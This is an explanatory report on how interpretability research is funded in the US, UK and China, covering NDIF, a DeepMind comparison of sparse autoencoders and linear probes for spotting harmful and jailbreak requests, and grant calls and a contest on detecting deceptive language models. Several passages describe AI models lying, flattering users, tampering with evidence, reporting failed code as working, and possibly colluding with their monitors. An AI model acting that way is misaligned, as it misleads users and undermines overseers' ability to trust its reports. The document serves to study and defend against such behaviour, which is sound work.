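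The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Bau leads. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* lists the grant as running from May 2024 to April 2028, with $6.2 million committed by August 2025. The full grant is about an eighth of what DARPA budgeted for explainable AI.

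NDIF keeps large open models running on a shared computer at the University of Illinois and lets researchers experiment on them from a distance:

1. A researcher writes a short program on a laptop that specifies which internal activity to read and which to change, using a free software library called NNsight.
2. NNsight turns the program into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF runs the model with those operations inserted. Many people can share one copy of the model at the same time, so nobody has to load it separately.
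4. NDIF sends back the values that the researcher asked to keep.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate the code on a small Llama model with the prompt "The truth is the". Setting three neurons in one layer to a high value makes the model continue with a word of opposite meaning, such as "lie". The same few lines of code will run on the 405-billion-weight version, which is listed in *NDIF's Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*.

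*The Fabric*, from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), explains that NDIF gives researchers far more access to its models than commercial services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give to theirs. NDIF can't offer the same access to those commercial models, because it hosts only models whose owners have released the weights. Its publicly funded computers are free to researchers and teachers with an American affiliation or collaborator. *eDIF* (2025) describes a pilot of a European version, built with NDIF's help.

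The grant pays for computers, software and training, including courses developed with a network of 63 universities and colleges. Users can choose what to investigate, such as how a model adds numbers or how it deceives people. NDIF makes intervention tests cheap to run, so it probably influences methods more than subjects. That makes the grant worthwhile for anyone who wants academics to test explanations instead of just drawing them.

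In *AI Action Plan RFI*, a submission to the US government, Bau and colleagues ask for lasting funding for projects such as NDIF. Bau directs NDIF, so the request is to be expected. They also point out that a system like NDIF lets outsiders experiment on a model without copying its weights, so a company could in principle open its best model to researchers while keeping the weights secret.

### A simpler method wins

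In 2024 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team mainly aimed to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them. A year later the team asked whether this work was producing anything useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the task of detecting when a user wants a chatbot to help cause harm, which people might care about even if they had no interest in interpretability.

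They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, the simplest form of the academics' old tool. The linear probe multiplies each number in a layer's activity by a learned weight, adds the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. The sparse autoencoder probes used only the scores of one or more features.

Smith and colleagues trained all the probes on about 4,000 labelled requests to a Gemma chat model. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are tricks to get a model to ignore its rules, such as telling it to play a character. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a nasty sentence contained. The main test used about 3,850 requests from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmful-looking but harmless requests that were not in the training data. The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to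 do well on this test, because a detector based on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

| Probe | On requests like those in training | On new kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activity | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One sparse autoencoder feature | Poor | Much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 features | Good | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

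Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also ran linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activity, and these did worse on new kinds of request than probes on the original activity. So the autoencoders apparently lost information needed for the task.

The features did help in one way, by showing the team that the harmful and harmless training requests differed in trivial formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before the comparison. That may have helped the linear probe, which could otherwise have learned to detect brackets.

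Smith and colleagues decided to make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They turned to comparing the internals of different models, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. They suspected that the field was "over-invested" in sparse autoencoders, though they did not call the method useless. It is unusual for a company team to say this about a method it had put so much into and had just given away.

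A linear probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. Olah's 2021 call was for methods that could discover problems nobody had expected, and one test on harmful requests gives little evidence of whether a method can do that. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case a sparse autoencoder would be right not to find one. They answer that several other groups had also reported negative results on other tasks, and that if sparse autoencoders were really a big advance, it should not be so hard to find a practical task where they win.

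*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, one of the parallel studies, also found that sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler methods under difficult conditions. Subhash and Josh did the work in a mentoring scheme under Neel Nanda, who is also one of the DeepMind team's authors. They warn that the loss function, which measures how accurately a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activity, may be a poor guide to whether its features are useful. Researchers had been competing to improve this loss, which was easy to measure.

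The outcome also suits the language researchers, who had spent years on probes and the baselines needed to judge them, and had complained that the newcomers ignored both.

### From understanding a network to catching a liar

OpenAI made its own offer to academics in December 2023, when it and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, set aside $10 million for *Superalignment Fast Grants*. At least half came from Schmidt's philanthropy, according to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*. University labs, non-profits and individuals could get $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised a reply within four weeks of the deadline.

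Olah's call had taken pages to explain what counted as mechanistic understanding. OpenAI asked two questions: how can we understand a model's internals, and can we use this to build an "AI lie detector"? Later funders have asked for much the same thing. UK AISI's *Interpretability*, part of the research agenda for Britain's Alignment Project, has lie detection as a main problem, and Schmidt's foundation made deception the subject of its 2026 call. A lie detector doesn't require anyone to understand a whole network, so a probe that takes little compute is enough if it works. The DeepMind results and the funders' demands therefore both encourage researchers to move from seeking complete explanations to building tools they can test on bad behaviour.

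According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI's contribution to the British project is $7.5 million, and the first round covers 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI said its money would not affect which projects the organisers chose.

Companies increasingly pay people directly, through fellowships. Over 200 people have passed through Anthropic's Fellows Program since early 2025, and more than 65% have published work from it. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) describes a four-month placement that requires no previous publications and pays about $65,000 in total, nearly as much as OpenAI's student fellowship paid in living costs for a whole year. MATS, the non-profit mentoring scheme in which Subhash and Josh worked, offered $5,000 a month for ten weeks in autumn 2026, plus housing and $8,000 a month for computing. Its mentors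 include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Mentors usually have a large say in what newcomers work on, so these companies can influence research that others fund.

Other company programmes in late 2026 are broader or smaller:

- Google's charitable arm put $13 million into fellowships that include 148 new doctoral students in 38 countries. Rojas (2026), in *Google backs 148 PhD fellows with $13 million for AI research*, reports 11 research areas across AI and computer science, and the money comes with mentoring from Google's researchers.
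- Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its own model-training service, for safety research on open-weight models. Interpretability isn't one of its three headings.
- A company called Mace AI is paying for one doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability, explainability and safety, according to UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026).

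Inside the main labs, mechanistic interpretability has become one safety method among several. Anthropic's fellowship lists it alongside AI control, security and model welfare. A 2025 survey of the field by Arb Research, funded by Open Philanthropy, found that interpretability at OpenAI was one of many topics under a general safety group. It found no named successor to the Superalignment team, which had launched the Fast Grants. Google DeepMind's team had kept sparse autoencoders as a tool, but improving them was no longer a main goal.

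Even researchers Anthropic pays may not get access to Claude's internals. A 2026 job posting for one branch of its fellows programme says that fellows will mainly use outside resources, such as open-source models and public interfaces. A fellow who wants to run an intervention test will usually have to use a model like Llama or Gemma, as a university researcher would.

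## China's programme for explainable and general AI, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022 the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) began taking proposals for a research programme with "explainable" in its title. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) describes the NSFC as the main issuer of research funding calls in China, so many university groups have reason to follow its calls. For this programme, the NSFC has mostly asked for mathematical theory, new kinds of model and AI tools for scientists, and hardly ever for explanations of existing models, although the title suggests a Chinese counterpart to DARPA's programme.

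### Replacing the black box

The first annual guide, NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* (2022), gives the reasoning for the programme. Deep learning had produced important breakthroughs, but its models were hard to explain, were easy to fool with altered inputs, needed a lot of data and computing power, and had little theory behind them. The NSFC wanted to overcome these "black-box algorithms" by combining rules with learning. It wanted the resulting methods to work on speech, images, video and other material, which is roughly what "general" means in the title. It also wanted to support China's leading position in international scientific competition.

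The programme has had the same three core problems every year:

- The basic principles of deep learning. Researchers should find out how a model depends on its hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training. They should also develop mathematical theory about which functions a network can approximate, how its errors on new data compare with its errors in training, and whether training settles on a solution.
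- Explainable and general methods. These should combine rules with learning, be accurate, and need few labelled examples.
- Applications in science. Researchers should build physics models, algorithms and open databases, and use them on difficult scientific problems.

None of these involves giving a user the reasons for a decision or finding the parts of a trained model that cause its behaviour. Ann's bank might use a theorem about errors on new data to predict how often a type of credit model will go wrong, but it can't use the theorem to explain to Ann why the model refused her.

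The idea of combining rules and learning is older than the programme. In *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Towards Third-Generation AI"), Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Su Hang (2020) of Tsinghua University argued that AI had always had two competing traditions. Symbolic AI, which dominated until the 1980s, reasons with explicit symbols and rules, while neural networks learn from examples. The researchers thought explainable and robust AI would need both. They acknowledged an NSFC grant, so the foundation was already supporting people who held this view two years before it started a programme based on it.

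A bank might build into its credit model a rule that an extra missed payment can never improve an applicant's score, and have the model learn everything else from the data. NSFC's own examples come mostly from mathematics and science. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) calls for systems that combine deep learning with formal logic and prove theorems. NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026) calls for networks with geometric symmetries, such as rotation, built into their design, and for generative models whose outputs strictly obey conservation laws.

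A physicist can understand such a model better because it contains some equations that physicists already use. This resembles Cynthia Rudin's argument for building readable models instead of explaining black boxes, but it doesn't go as far. In Rudin's approach, readable rules make up the whole model, whereas a conservation law only limits what a network can output and leaves its weights unreadable.

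Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese word can mean either "explainable" or "interpretable", according to a note to the English version of the NSFC's 2025 guide. That version uses "explainable", while NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) uses "interpretable". Anyone counting programmes by their English titles could therefore classify this one as interpretability research and badly misjudge what it funds.

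### The sums, and what they have to buy

The NSFC funds three types of project. Cultivation projects are small and exploratory. Key support projects go to groups that already have good results. Integration projects are larger and meant for research directions with major practical value. Applicants need a senior professional title, and postdocs and graduate students can't apply. OpenAI's Fast Grants, by contrast, included fellowships for graduate students.

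The amounts below, in millions of yuan, come from the five guides, including NSFC's *Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects* (2023) and *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2024年度项目指南* (2024).

| Year | Cultivation projects | Key support projects | Integration projects | Planned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20–25 at 0.8 | 6–8 at 3 | None | 34–44 |
| 2023 | 25–30 at 0.8 | 6–8 at 3 | None | 38–48 |
| 2024 | 25 at up to 0.8 | 6 at 3 | None | Up to 38 |
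| 2025 | 15 at 0.4 | 6 at 3 | 3 at 8–12 | 48–60 |
| 2026 | None | 5 at 2 | 4 at 3–5 | 22–30 |

The budget for the five years totals 180 to 220 million yuan, or about $25 million to $31 million. That is close to the 45 billion won South Korea planned for explainability over the same years, and less than half of DARPA's budget for it. The figures are plans rather than awards and cover only direct costs, meaning equipment, running expenses and labour.

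The programme has moved away from small projects, for which a professor could propose an unusual idea about why networks learn. It offered about 25 of them in 2024, about 15 in 2025, worth half as much, and none in 2026. The four other NSFC programmes that NYU Shanghai describes in detail for 2026 all kept small projects, at about 600,000 yuan each, so this was not a general policy. Perhaps the managers of the explainable AI programme now want to combine earlier results instead of starting new lines of work.

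The larger projects have very ambitious deliverables. One integration project in the NSFC's 2026 guide must build a model that diagnoses disease from tissue slides, with at least 30 billion weights, data on 500,000 patients from at least 100 centres, and validation in at least 100 medical institutions. Another must produce at least three prototype aerospace engines with different levels of thrust. Each project can receive at most 5 million yuan, or about $690,000. That is far too little to develop three engines. Others are presumably paying for most of the work in both projects, so it would be a mistake to credit the whole result to the NSFC's call.

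The guides set many numerical targets, but none for the quality of an explanation. In 2022 the NSFC asked for a general framework that could match existing accuracy with a ten-thousandth of the data, handle at least three kinds of data, and be explainable. It did not say how to judge whether a project had met the explainability requirement. DARPA, by contrast, tried to measure whether explanations helped people.

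### Sorting the 77 directions

Each guide lists research directions, and an application has to fit one of them. The table counts each direction once, classified by the main thing a project would have to produce rather than by words like "explainable" in the title.

- Explaining trained models: an account of why an existing model gives its outputs, or of what happens inside it.
- Theory: mathematics or experiments about how networks learn in general.
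- New architectures and methods: a new network, training method, dataset or general computing system.
- AI for science: a result or tool for a science, medicine or engineering, including mathematical solvers.
- Safety: protection against attacks, privacy leaks, unfairness or unreliable behaviour.

| Year | Explaining trained models | Theory | New architectures and methods | AI for science | Safety | All |
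|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| 2023 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| 2024 | 0 | 3 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 19 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 17 |
| 2026 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 0 | 10 | 31 | 32 | 4 | 77 |

The zeros depend partly on three judgement calls. In 2024 and 2025 the NSFC asked why large models can learn from examples in a prompt and why step-by-step reasoning helps them. One of the 2026 integration projects is meant to study when networks tend to memorise and when they tend to reason. A researcher could study any of these by examining a trained model's internals. They count as theory here because the NSFC wants general principles and guidance for training, but a more generous reader could move all three to the first column, bringing its total to three out of 77.

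Several science directions mention explanation. In 2025 the NSFC asked for explainable AI to reveal the mechanisms of chemical reactions, and for an explainable model to diagnose rare diseases. The first project is mainly meant to explain the chemistry. The second is closer to what DARPA or the Korean ministry wanted, since a doctor would use the model's reasons for a diagnosis. But the project has to build a new diagnostic model, so it counts as AI for science.

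Other doubtful cases affect only the middle columns. The 2022, 2023 and 2024 directions on differential equations count as science, though they cover both using networks to solve equations and using equations to design networks. The 2024 guide has one direction open to almost any relevant method and another on quantum computing. Both count as new methods, as do the 2025 and 2026 directions on simulated worlds that obey physical laws.

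Counting directions also makes theory look better funded than it probably was. Until 2026, every theory direction was in the cultivation category, which had the smallest grants. If the 15 cultivation projects of 2025 were split evenly across the category's five directions, theory's two directions would get six projects, worth 2.4 million yuan in total. That is at most 5% of the year's money, although theory accounts for 12% of the directions.

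The programme included safety from the start but later dropped it. The 2022 guide has one direction on safe and reliable AI and another on privacy. The 2023 safety direction has "privacy-preserving" in its title but also covers adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The NSFC's 2024 guide has a direction called "AI safety issues", which includes attacks and defences, poisoned training data, privacy, and ways to rate the fairness and reliability of models, including large ones. A researcher who used this funding to find and remove backdoors could have done safety-relevant work, perhaps by studying a model's internals. But the direction doesn't mention models that deceive their users or resist control, which were the subjects of Britain's Alignment Project and OpenAI's grants.

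No safety direction appears in 2025 or 2026. The closest is a part of the 2026 project on simulated worlds that covers robots planning within limits on risk. The NSFC may be funding safety work through other programmes. Its 2026 programme on intelligent software, which NYU Shanghai also describes, includes formal verification (proving that software meets a specification) of systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

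### Why some networks learn late

The programme favours a kind of theory that looks very different from a saliency map. The phenomena the NSFC listed in 2025 include grokking, in which a network first fits its training data while doing badly on new data, then much later starts doing well on new data too. *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (Zhou, Zhang and Xu, 2024), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, offers an explanation.

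Zhou and colleagues build on an observation that two of them had worked on for years, that a network learning a curve usually picks up the slow, broad waves before the rapid wiggles. They argue that grokking happens when the training data contain a misleading wave of the kind the network tends to learn first.

Their simplest experiment illustrates this. The network has to learn the curve sin 6x, which completes six waves in the space where sin x completes one. The two curves cross at certain points, such as x = 72 degrees, where both are about 0.95. At 15 degrees they are far apart, with sin x at 0.26 and sin 6x at 1. Training data taken only from the crossing points would fit both curves, so it could not show which one the network was supposed to learn.

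Zhou and colleagues built a training set of 65 points. They chose 20 because sin x and sin 6x nearly agree there, and ten more because sin 3x and sin 6x do. The other 35 came from evenly across the range. The training then went like this:

1. At the start, the network's output was almost zero everywhere.
2. After 2,000 passes through the data, it resembled sin x. The error on the training points was falling, but the error on new points had risen, because sin x is wrong nearly everywhere else.
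3. After 35,000 passes, the network had learned the rapid wave too. It now matched sin 6x, and the error on new points fell.

The delay disappeared with 1,000 training points, and also with 65 evenly spaced ones. This is a proper test of the explanation, which predicts that better sampling will remove the misleading slow wave and therefore the grokking.

They found a similar pattern in a task where the network must output the product of ten inputs, each either 1 or −1. The smaller the share of the 1,024 possible cases in the training set, the stronger the false slow waves, and the later the network's error on new cases fell. They also produced grokking with handwritten digits by starting the network with unusually large weights. Such a network no longer has a bias towards slow waves and first fits false rapid ones, which come from having only 1,000 training images.

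The digit experiment extends the explanation to more cases but makes it less specific, because "the network learned the wrong frequencies first" can now mean slow ones or fast ones, depending on the starting weights. The first experiment shows grokking in data that the researchers had arranged to mislead the network, so it doesn't show how often ordinary data mislead a network in the same way. Zhou and colleagues say they have only experimental evidence and no full theory, and that their explanation may not apply to language-like data such as the small arithmetic tasks where other researchers first discovered grokking.

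This research is interpretability only in a broad sense. It concerns how networks learn, but it wouldn't explain why a particular model gave a particular answer, and it isn't relevant to safety. Each experiment took a few minutes on a computer with a single graphics card, so a mathematics department could easily do this work on a small grant.

The acknowledgements list the National Key R&D Program of China, two NSFC grants, a Shanghai city project and the university's computing centres. They identify the NSFC grants only by number, so they don't establish whether the explainable AI programme helped fund the work. The dates suggest that the NSFC added a subject researchers were already studying. Xu had published on slow waves by 2019, three years before the programme began. The paper on grokking came out in May 2024, and the NSFC first named grokking in its guide in January 2025.

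### Explaining trained models in Shanghai

Chinese universities study trained models, even though the NSFC rarely asks for this work in its guides. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describes a network's output as a sum of "interactions" between parts of its input.

In an invented example, a language model scores a possible next word for a sentence containing "theory" and "relativity". The score is 0 with both words hidden, 0.5 with only "theory" visible, 1 with only "relativity" visible, and 4 with both visible. The two words contribute 1.5 separately, so the remaining 2.5 comes from their appearing together. This is an AND interaction, which occurs only when every word in the group is visible. The method also includes OR interactions, which occur when at least one word in the group is visible.

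*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relies on a theorem that such a list of interactions can reproduce the network's output for every way of hiding parts of the input. An image divided into ten patches has 1,024 such versions. The list can contain as many interactions as there are versions to match, so any function has an exact description of this kind. The match is therefore not strong evidence that the interactions are the network's real reasoning. The interesting claim is that a well-trained network needs only a few of these interactions and the rest are close to zero.

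The group uses the interactions to study overfitting, in which a network learns chance patterns in its training data that don't help with new data. Cheng and colleagues trained several image networks and a small language model past the point where overfitting began. The interactions were mostly simple at that point, involving few parts of the input. Further training added mainly interactions of medium complexity. Medium-complexity interactions also appeared when the group deliberately added useless patterns to a good network. This supports the idea that simple interactions carry over to new data better than complex ones.

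*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) applies the same approach to legal cases, using four language models, two of them built for law. It measures what share of a model's interactions agrees with expert knowledge. A model might reach the correct verdict because it connected the word "knife" with the wrong person's name, and a test of its verdicts alone would miss this error. Checking for such errors is closer to safety-relevant work than anything in the 2025 or 2026 guides. But the method examines a model's responses to altered inputs rather than its internal parts, so it can't identify the mechanism that made the bad connection.

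*Llama Scope* (2024) describes how a team at Fudan University in Shanghai used sparse autoencoders, an approach Anthropic had made popular, to extract millions of features from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Its references include Google DeepMind's work on improving sparse autoencoders, one of Anthropic's monthly updates, and a list of project ideas from the safety organisation Apollo Research. So Western companies influenced university research in China too, without giving a grant.

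### More money, and more say for companies

The NSFC's programme is small next to the AI project in Science and Technology Innovation 2030, a set of national projects. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南* (2020) offered 560 million yuan for 22 tasks. Its *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022) offered 472 million yuan for 16, more than twice what the NSFC planned to spend over five years.

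Only a little of this could have gone to explanation. The ministry's draft call, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议* (2020), proposed to achieve explainability through new networks modelled on the brain, much as the NSFC later did. In 2022 explainability was one of seven topics in a task on foundation models. Projects under that task had to make models 20% more trustworthy by adding knowledge to them, and pass a test of statistical significance. The ministry didn't say how to measure trustworthiness.

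Another 2022 task, on human-machine cooperation, required raising users' trust in the system by at least 20%, whereas DARPA's goal had been appropriate trust. A task on education instead required a method for judging whether explanations of a model's output are reasonable and effective, and trials lasting at least a year. This is a clearer requirement to test explanations than any in the NSFC's guides.

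For most of the applied tasks, including the one on foundation models, the Ministry of Science and Technology required at least two yuan of other funding for every yuan it provided. This money could come from a local government or a company, for instance. Basic theory needed no matching money. A company that contributes gets a say in applied research without running a grant programme, and its influence would be hard to see in a paper that thanked only the ministry.

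Shanghai's city government has companies help propose, fund and judge basic research projects. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *上海市科学技术委员会关于发布2025年度基础研究计划“探索者计划”（第一批）项目申报指南的通知* (2025) describes them as setting the exam questions and marking the answers. The call offers 1 million yuan for one AI project, which aims to predict how materials corrode in nuclear reactors with over 85% accuracy. That project isn't about interpretability, but a bank or a chatbot company could use the same arrangement to ask for explanations that suit its own needs.

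Companies also work with universities directly. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* lists a branch of the online retailer JD's AI research institute under Nanjing University. The survey of language researchers by Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues found that company funding was about as common among professors in China as in the United States, but it doesn't show how much of that funding went to interpretability.

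## American agencies and foundations ask for tests on large models

American funders increasingly want academics to study existing large language models and show that their findings are useful, whereas China's science foundation paid mostly for new kinds of model. Two American foundations and three federal agencies launched funding calls or programmes along these lines between early 2025 and mid-2026.

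### Open Philanthropy wants useful results

In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked for methods that might lead to a full understanding of one modern network. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) puts less weight on understanding and more on use. The foundation expected to spend about $40 million in five months on grants of $50,000 to $5 million, with more available if the applications were good. It would pay for anything from a computing bill to a new professor's laboratory.

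The call lists 21 research areas, seven of them under "model transparency", which covers most of the interpretability work. Open Philanthropy said that interpretability had few real-world uses so far, and that researchers knew of few cases where it beat black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites, including only one of the seven on transparency. That area covered using knowledge of a model's internals for realistic tasks, such as steering its behaviour or finding inputs that make it misbehave. Other transparency areas included benchmarks for comparing methods, probes for monitoring models, and ways to find features without sparse autoencoders. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for proposals to build more transparent language models, which is roughly the approach that Cynthia Rudin recommends and the Chinese foundation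 favours.

Open Philanthropy also favoured research on estimating how often a model will do something rare and very bad, which it listed outside the transparency group. If a model misbehaves disastrously once in ten million conversations, a tester who runs 100,000 has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. Researchers might instead estimate the risk from the structure of the model's internal activity. Open Philanthropy hoped this work would bring the safety benefits of interpretability without anyone having to understand a particular model in full detail.

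The foundation admitted that its list favoured subjects its grant evaluators already knew, and said the list wasn't meant to rank subjects by importance. An evaluator's background can therefore affect what academics get paid to study, even if nobody intends it to.

TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), from Ohio State University, reports that the university's staff have received over $800,000 from the foundation for research on how AI systems fail in new situations, unintended behaviour by AI agents, and whether language models collude with the systems that monitor them. This is a small sample of the foundation's funding. All three are safety subjects that a researcher could study without looking inside a model.

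### Can a model's internals give away a lie?

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, invited proposals for a pilot programme devoted entirely to interpretability. It offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years, and even a one-year project could request the full $1 million. Universities, national laboratories and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply. Applications closed on 26 May, and the foundation planned to announce its decisions that summer. It said it might invest significantly more if it saw signs of progress.

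The foundation wanted methods for detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour in language models. It defines deception as a contradiction between a model's output and what the model internally represents as true. Examples include claiming too much confidence, leaving out information the model knows the user needs, agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth, and tampering with evidence. Honest mistakes don't count, but they can look identical to lies in a model's behaviour, which makes deception a sensible subject for interpretability.

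Schmidt Sciences also required the new tools to do better than baselines that have no access to the model's weights. For correcting behaviour, it was especially interested in methods that beat both prompting (telling the model to be honest) and ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights without requiring anyone to understand them.

Research on how to train sparse autoencoders is out of scope unless it measures the effect on detecting or correcting deception. The same rule applies to research on using AI for science, on general auditing tools, and on predicting how a model will behave on new kinds of data. The study that traced addition to a helix would not have qualified, however good its intervention tests were.

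Schmidt Sciences' list of possible applications includes visual tools, such as dashboards that show users how truthful a model is being. Unusually for a call for new tools, the foundation was also interested in negative results, such as evidence that ordinary training consistently corrects deception better than any method based on interpretability.

### Three invented lie detectors

An invented example shows what the baseline rule does. A bank's chatbot has given customers 1,000 answers, of which 900 are honest and 100 are lies. One of the lies told Ann that a loan had no early repayment fee, just after the model had read a contract that listed one. Three teams build detectors:

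- The baseline team gives each conversation to a second language model and asks whether the chatbot lied. It never looks at the chatbot's internals.
- The display team finds an internal feature that it labels "dishonesty", and colours each answer from green to red according to how active the feature is.
- The probe team trains a linear probe on one layer's activity to tell lies from honest answers.

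A detector could catch every lie by flagging every answer, so each team adjusts its detector to flag exactly 45 of the 900 honest answers. The teams then repeat the test on another 1,000 answers, which also include 100 lies, but of a kind no team had prepared for.

| Detector | Uses the model's internals? | Familiar lies caught | New kinds of lie caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second language model | No | 70 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
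| Coloured display | Yes | 68 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 82 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

The display fails the rule because it turned red for 68 lies out of 100, and the bank could have caught 70 by asking another chatbot. Without that comparison, the display would look very impressive, and a screenshot of Ann's answer in red would be on the first page of the paper. The second test shows that the display mostly learned to recognise the kind of lie its builders had in mind.

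The probe passes as long as its lead over the baseline isn't due to chance. Suppose the probe caught 18 familiar lies that the baseline missed, and the baseline caught 6 that the probe missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time, so the probe's lead is probably real.

A weak baseline makes the rule easy to satisfy. If the display team had compared its work with a search for suspicious words that caught 30 lies, it would have passed easily. Reviewers therefore have to check that applicants compare their work with the best black-box method available, not one that is easy to beat.

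A strict version of the rule could also reject something useful. Perhaps the baseline missed 20 of the 68 lies that the display caught. If the bank flagged an answer whenever either detector did, it would catch 90 lies but might also get up to 90 false alarms. For a fair comparison, the bank would have to make both detectors stricter until their combined false alarms fell back to 45, then check whether together they still caught more than 70 lies.

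The probe's success wouldn't show that anybody understood how the chatbot lies. Schmidt Sciences calls probes trained on labelled examples the best current method for detecting deception. Its rule rewards researchers for getting something useful out of a model's internals, which is easier than explaining them.

### A competition with hidden lies

Schmidt Sciences is also running a contest on this question with the research group Cadenza Labs and NDIF, the service that lets academics experiment on large open models. Their *Red Team* is meant to find out which methods best detect lies, and how much access to a model's internals adds to black-box tools.

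"Red teams" create collections of lies told by language models, which they must keep private until the contest ends, and "blue teams" must build general-purpose detectors. The blue teams can practise on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. According to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability*, the blinded design should force blue teams to show that their tools reveal deception they weren't told about in advance. This is a much harder test than Golden Gate Claude, where Anthropic chose the feature and everyone knew what to look for.

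The organisers still need to tell when a model is lying rather than mistaken. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says consistently when it is under no pressure to lie. For instance, a model is lying if it sees its code fail a test and then reports that the code runs. This definition works for clear cases, but a model that gives the same false answer everywhere would count as sincere, so the contest may miss the models that lie most consistently.

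A red team can earn $25,000, plus up to $2,000 for computing. This is a small fraction of a research grant, and the red team's work gives every blue team a common test. DARPA planned common test problems for its earlier explainable AI programme but dropped them.

### One sentence in the AI Action Plan

The federal government turned to the same models in a White House policy document from July 2025, *America's AI Action Plan*, which includes an item headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The item's most important instruction is for DARPA to lead a technology programme on these three subjects with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards institute NIST. The instruction doesn't include a sum of money.

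Within days, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, listed interpretability among the "high-stakes gaps" that the plan overlooks, in its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). That was a little harsh, since the plan does have an item on interpretability, but the item is only one sentence long and has no budget.

That sentence led to AI Forge, which the agencies launched on 1 June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes one-year projects worth "$750K to $3M or higher", with several awards a year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, from the company that runs the programme's website, gives a first-round cap of $1.5 million including overheads, with computing funded separately. Ten awards a year at that cap would cost $15 million for labour and overheads, shared between interpretability and two other fields. DARPA's earlier programme averaged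 about $18 million a year for explainable AI alone.

Each university can submit only one proposal per round to AI Forge, on one problem, so colleagues have to compete inside the university first. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project, and DARPA must approve every foreign participant before the pitch stage. Many American AI laboratories rely on foreign students and postdocs, so these conditions could rule out or slow down some of the best teams. Schmidt Sciences, by contrast, took applications from anywhere.

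The programme had published no results by the autumn. In late August the website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes, and GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* described the first round as closed. Neither DARPA's programme page in late October nor the forum's site in late November named a winner.

### Five challenges, then two

DARPA's June 2026 report *AI Forge* sets 15 challenges for universities to address in their proposals, five of them under interpretability. The aim is "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that people can act on in a mission rather than in a routine setting.

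| Challenge | What a team would have to do | Does it need the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | Find which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and predict how they will behave under stress | Yes |
| Long-horizon failures | Trace a failure that appears only after many steps back to its cause | No, the challenge rules them out |
| Automated interpretability | Produce explanations for different users from text, images, sound and other sensors, and keep checking that they are true | Partly |
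| AI agents | Work out why an agent set certain goals, used certain tools and took a certain series of actions | Partly |
| Scientific discovery | Judge an AI system's scientific results when it knows more than the experts | Not necessarily |

The first challenge is closest to mechanistic research. DARPA complains that many current methods offer only correlations, such as "this feature mattered", and it wants causal claims that people can test. A list of scores for Ann's loan application would not be enough. The experiment that added a difference between names to Gemma's internal activity comes closer, but DARPA would also want to know what the model will do in untested situations.

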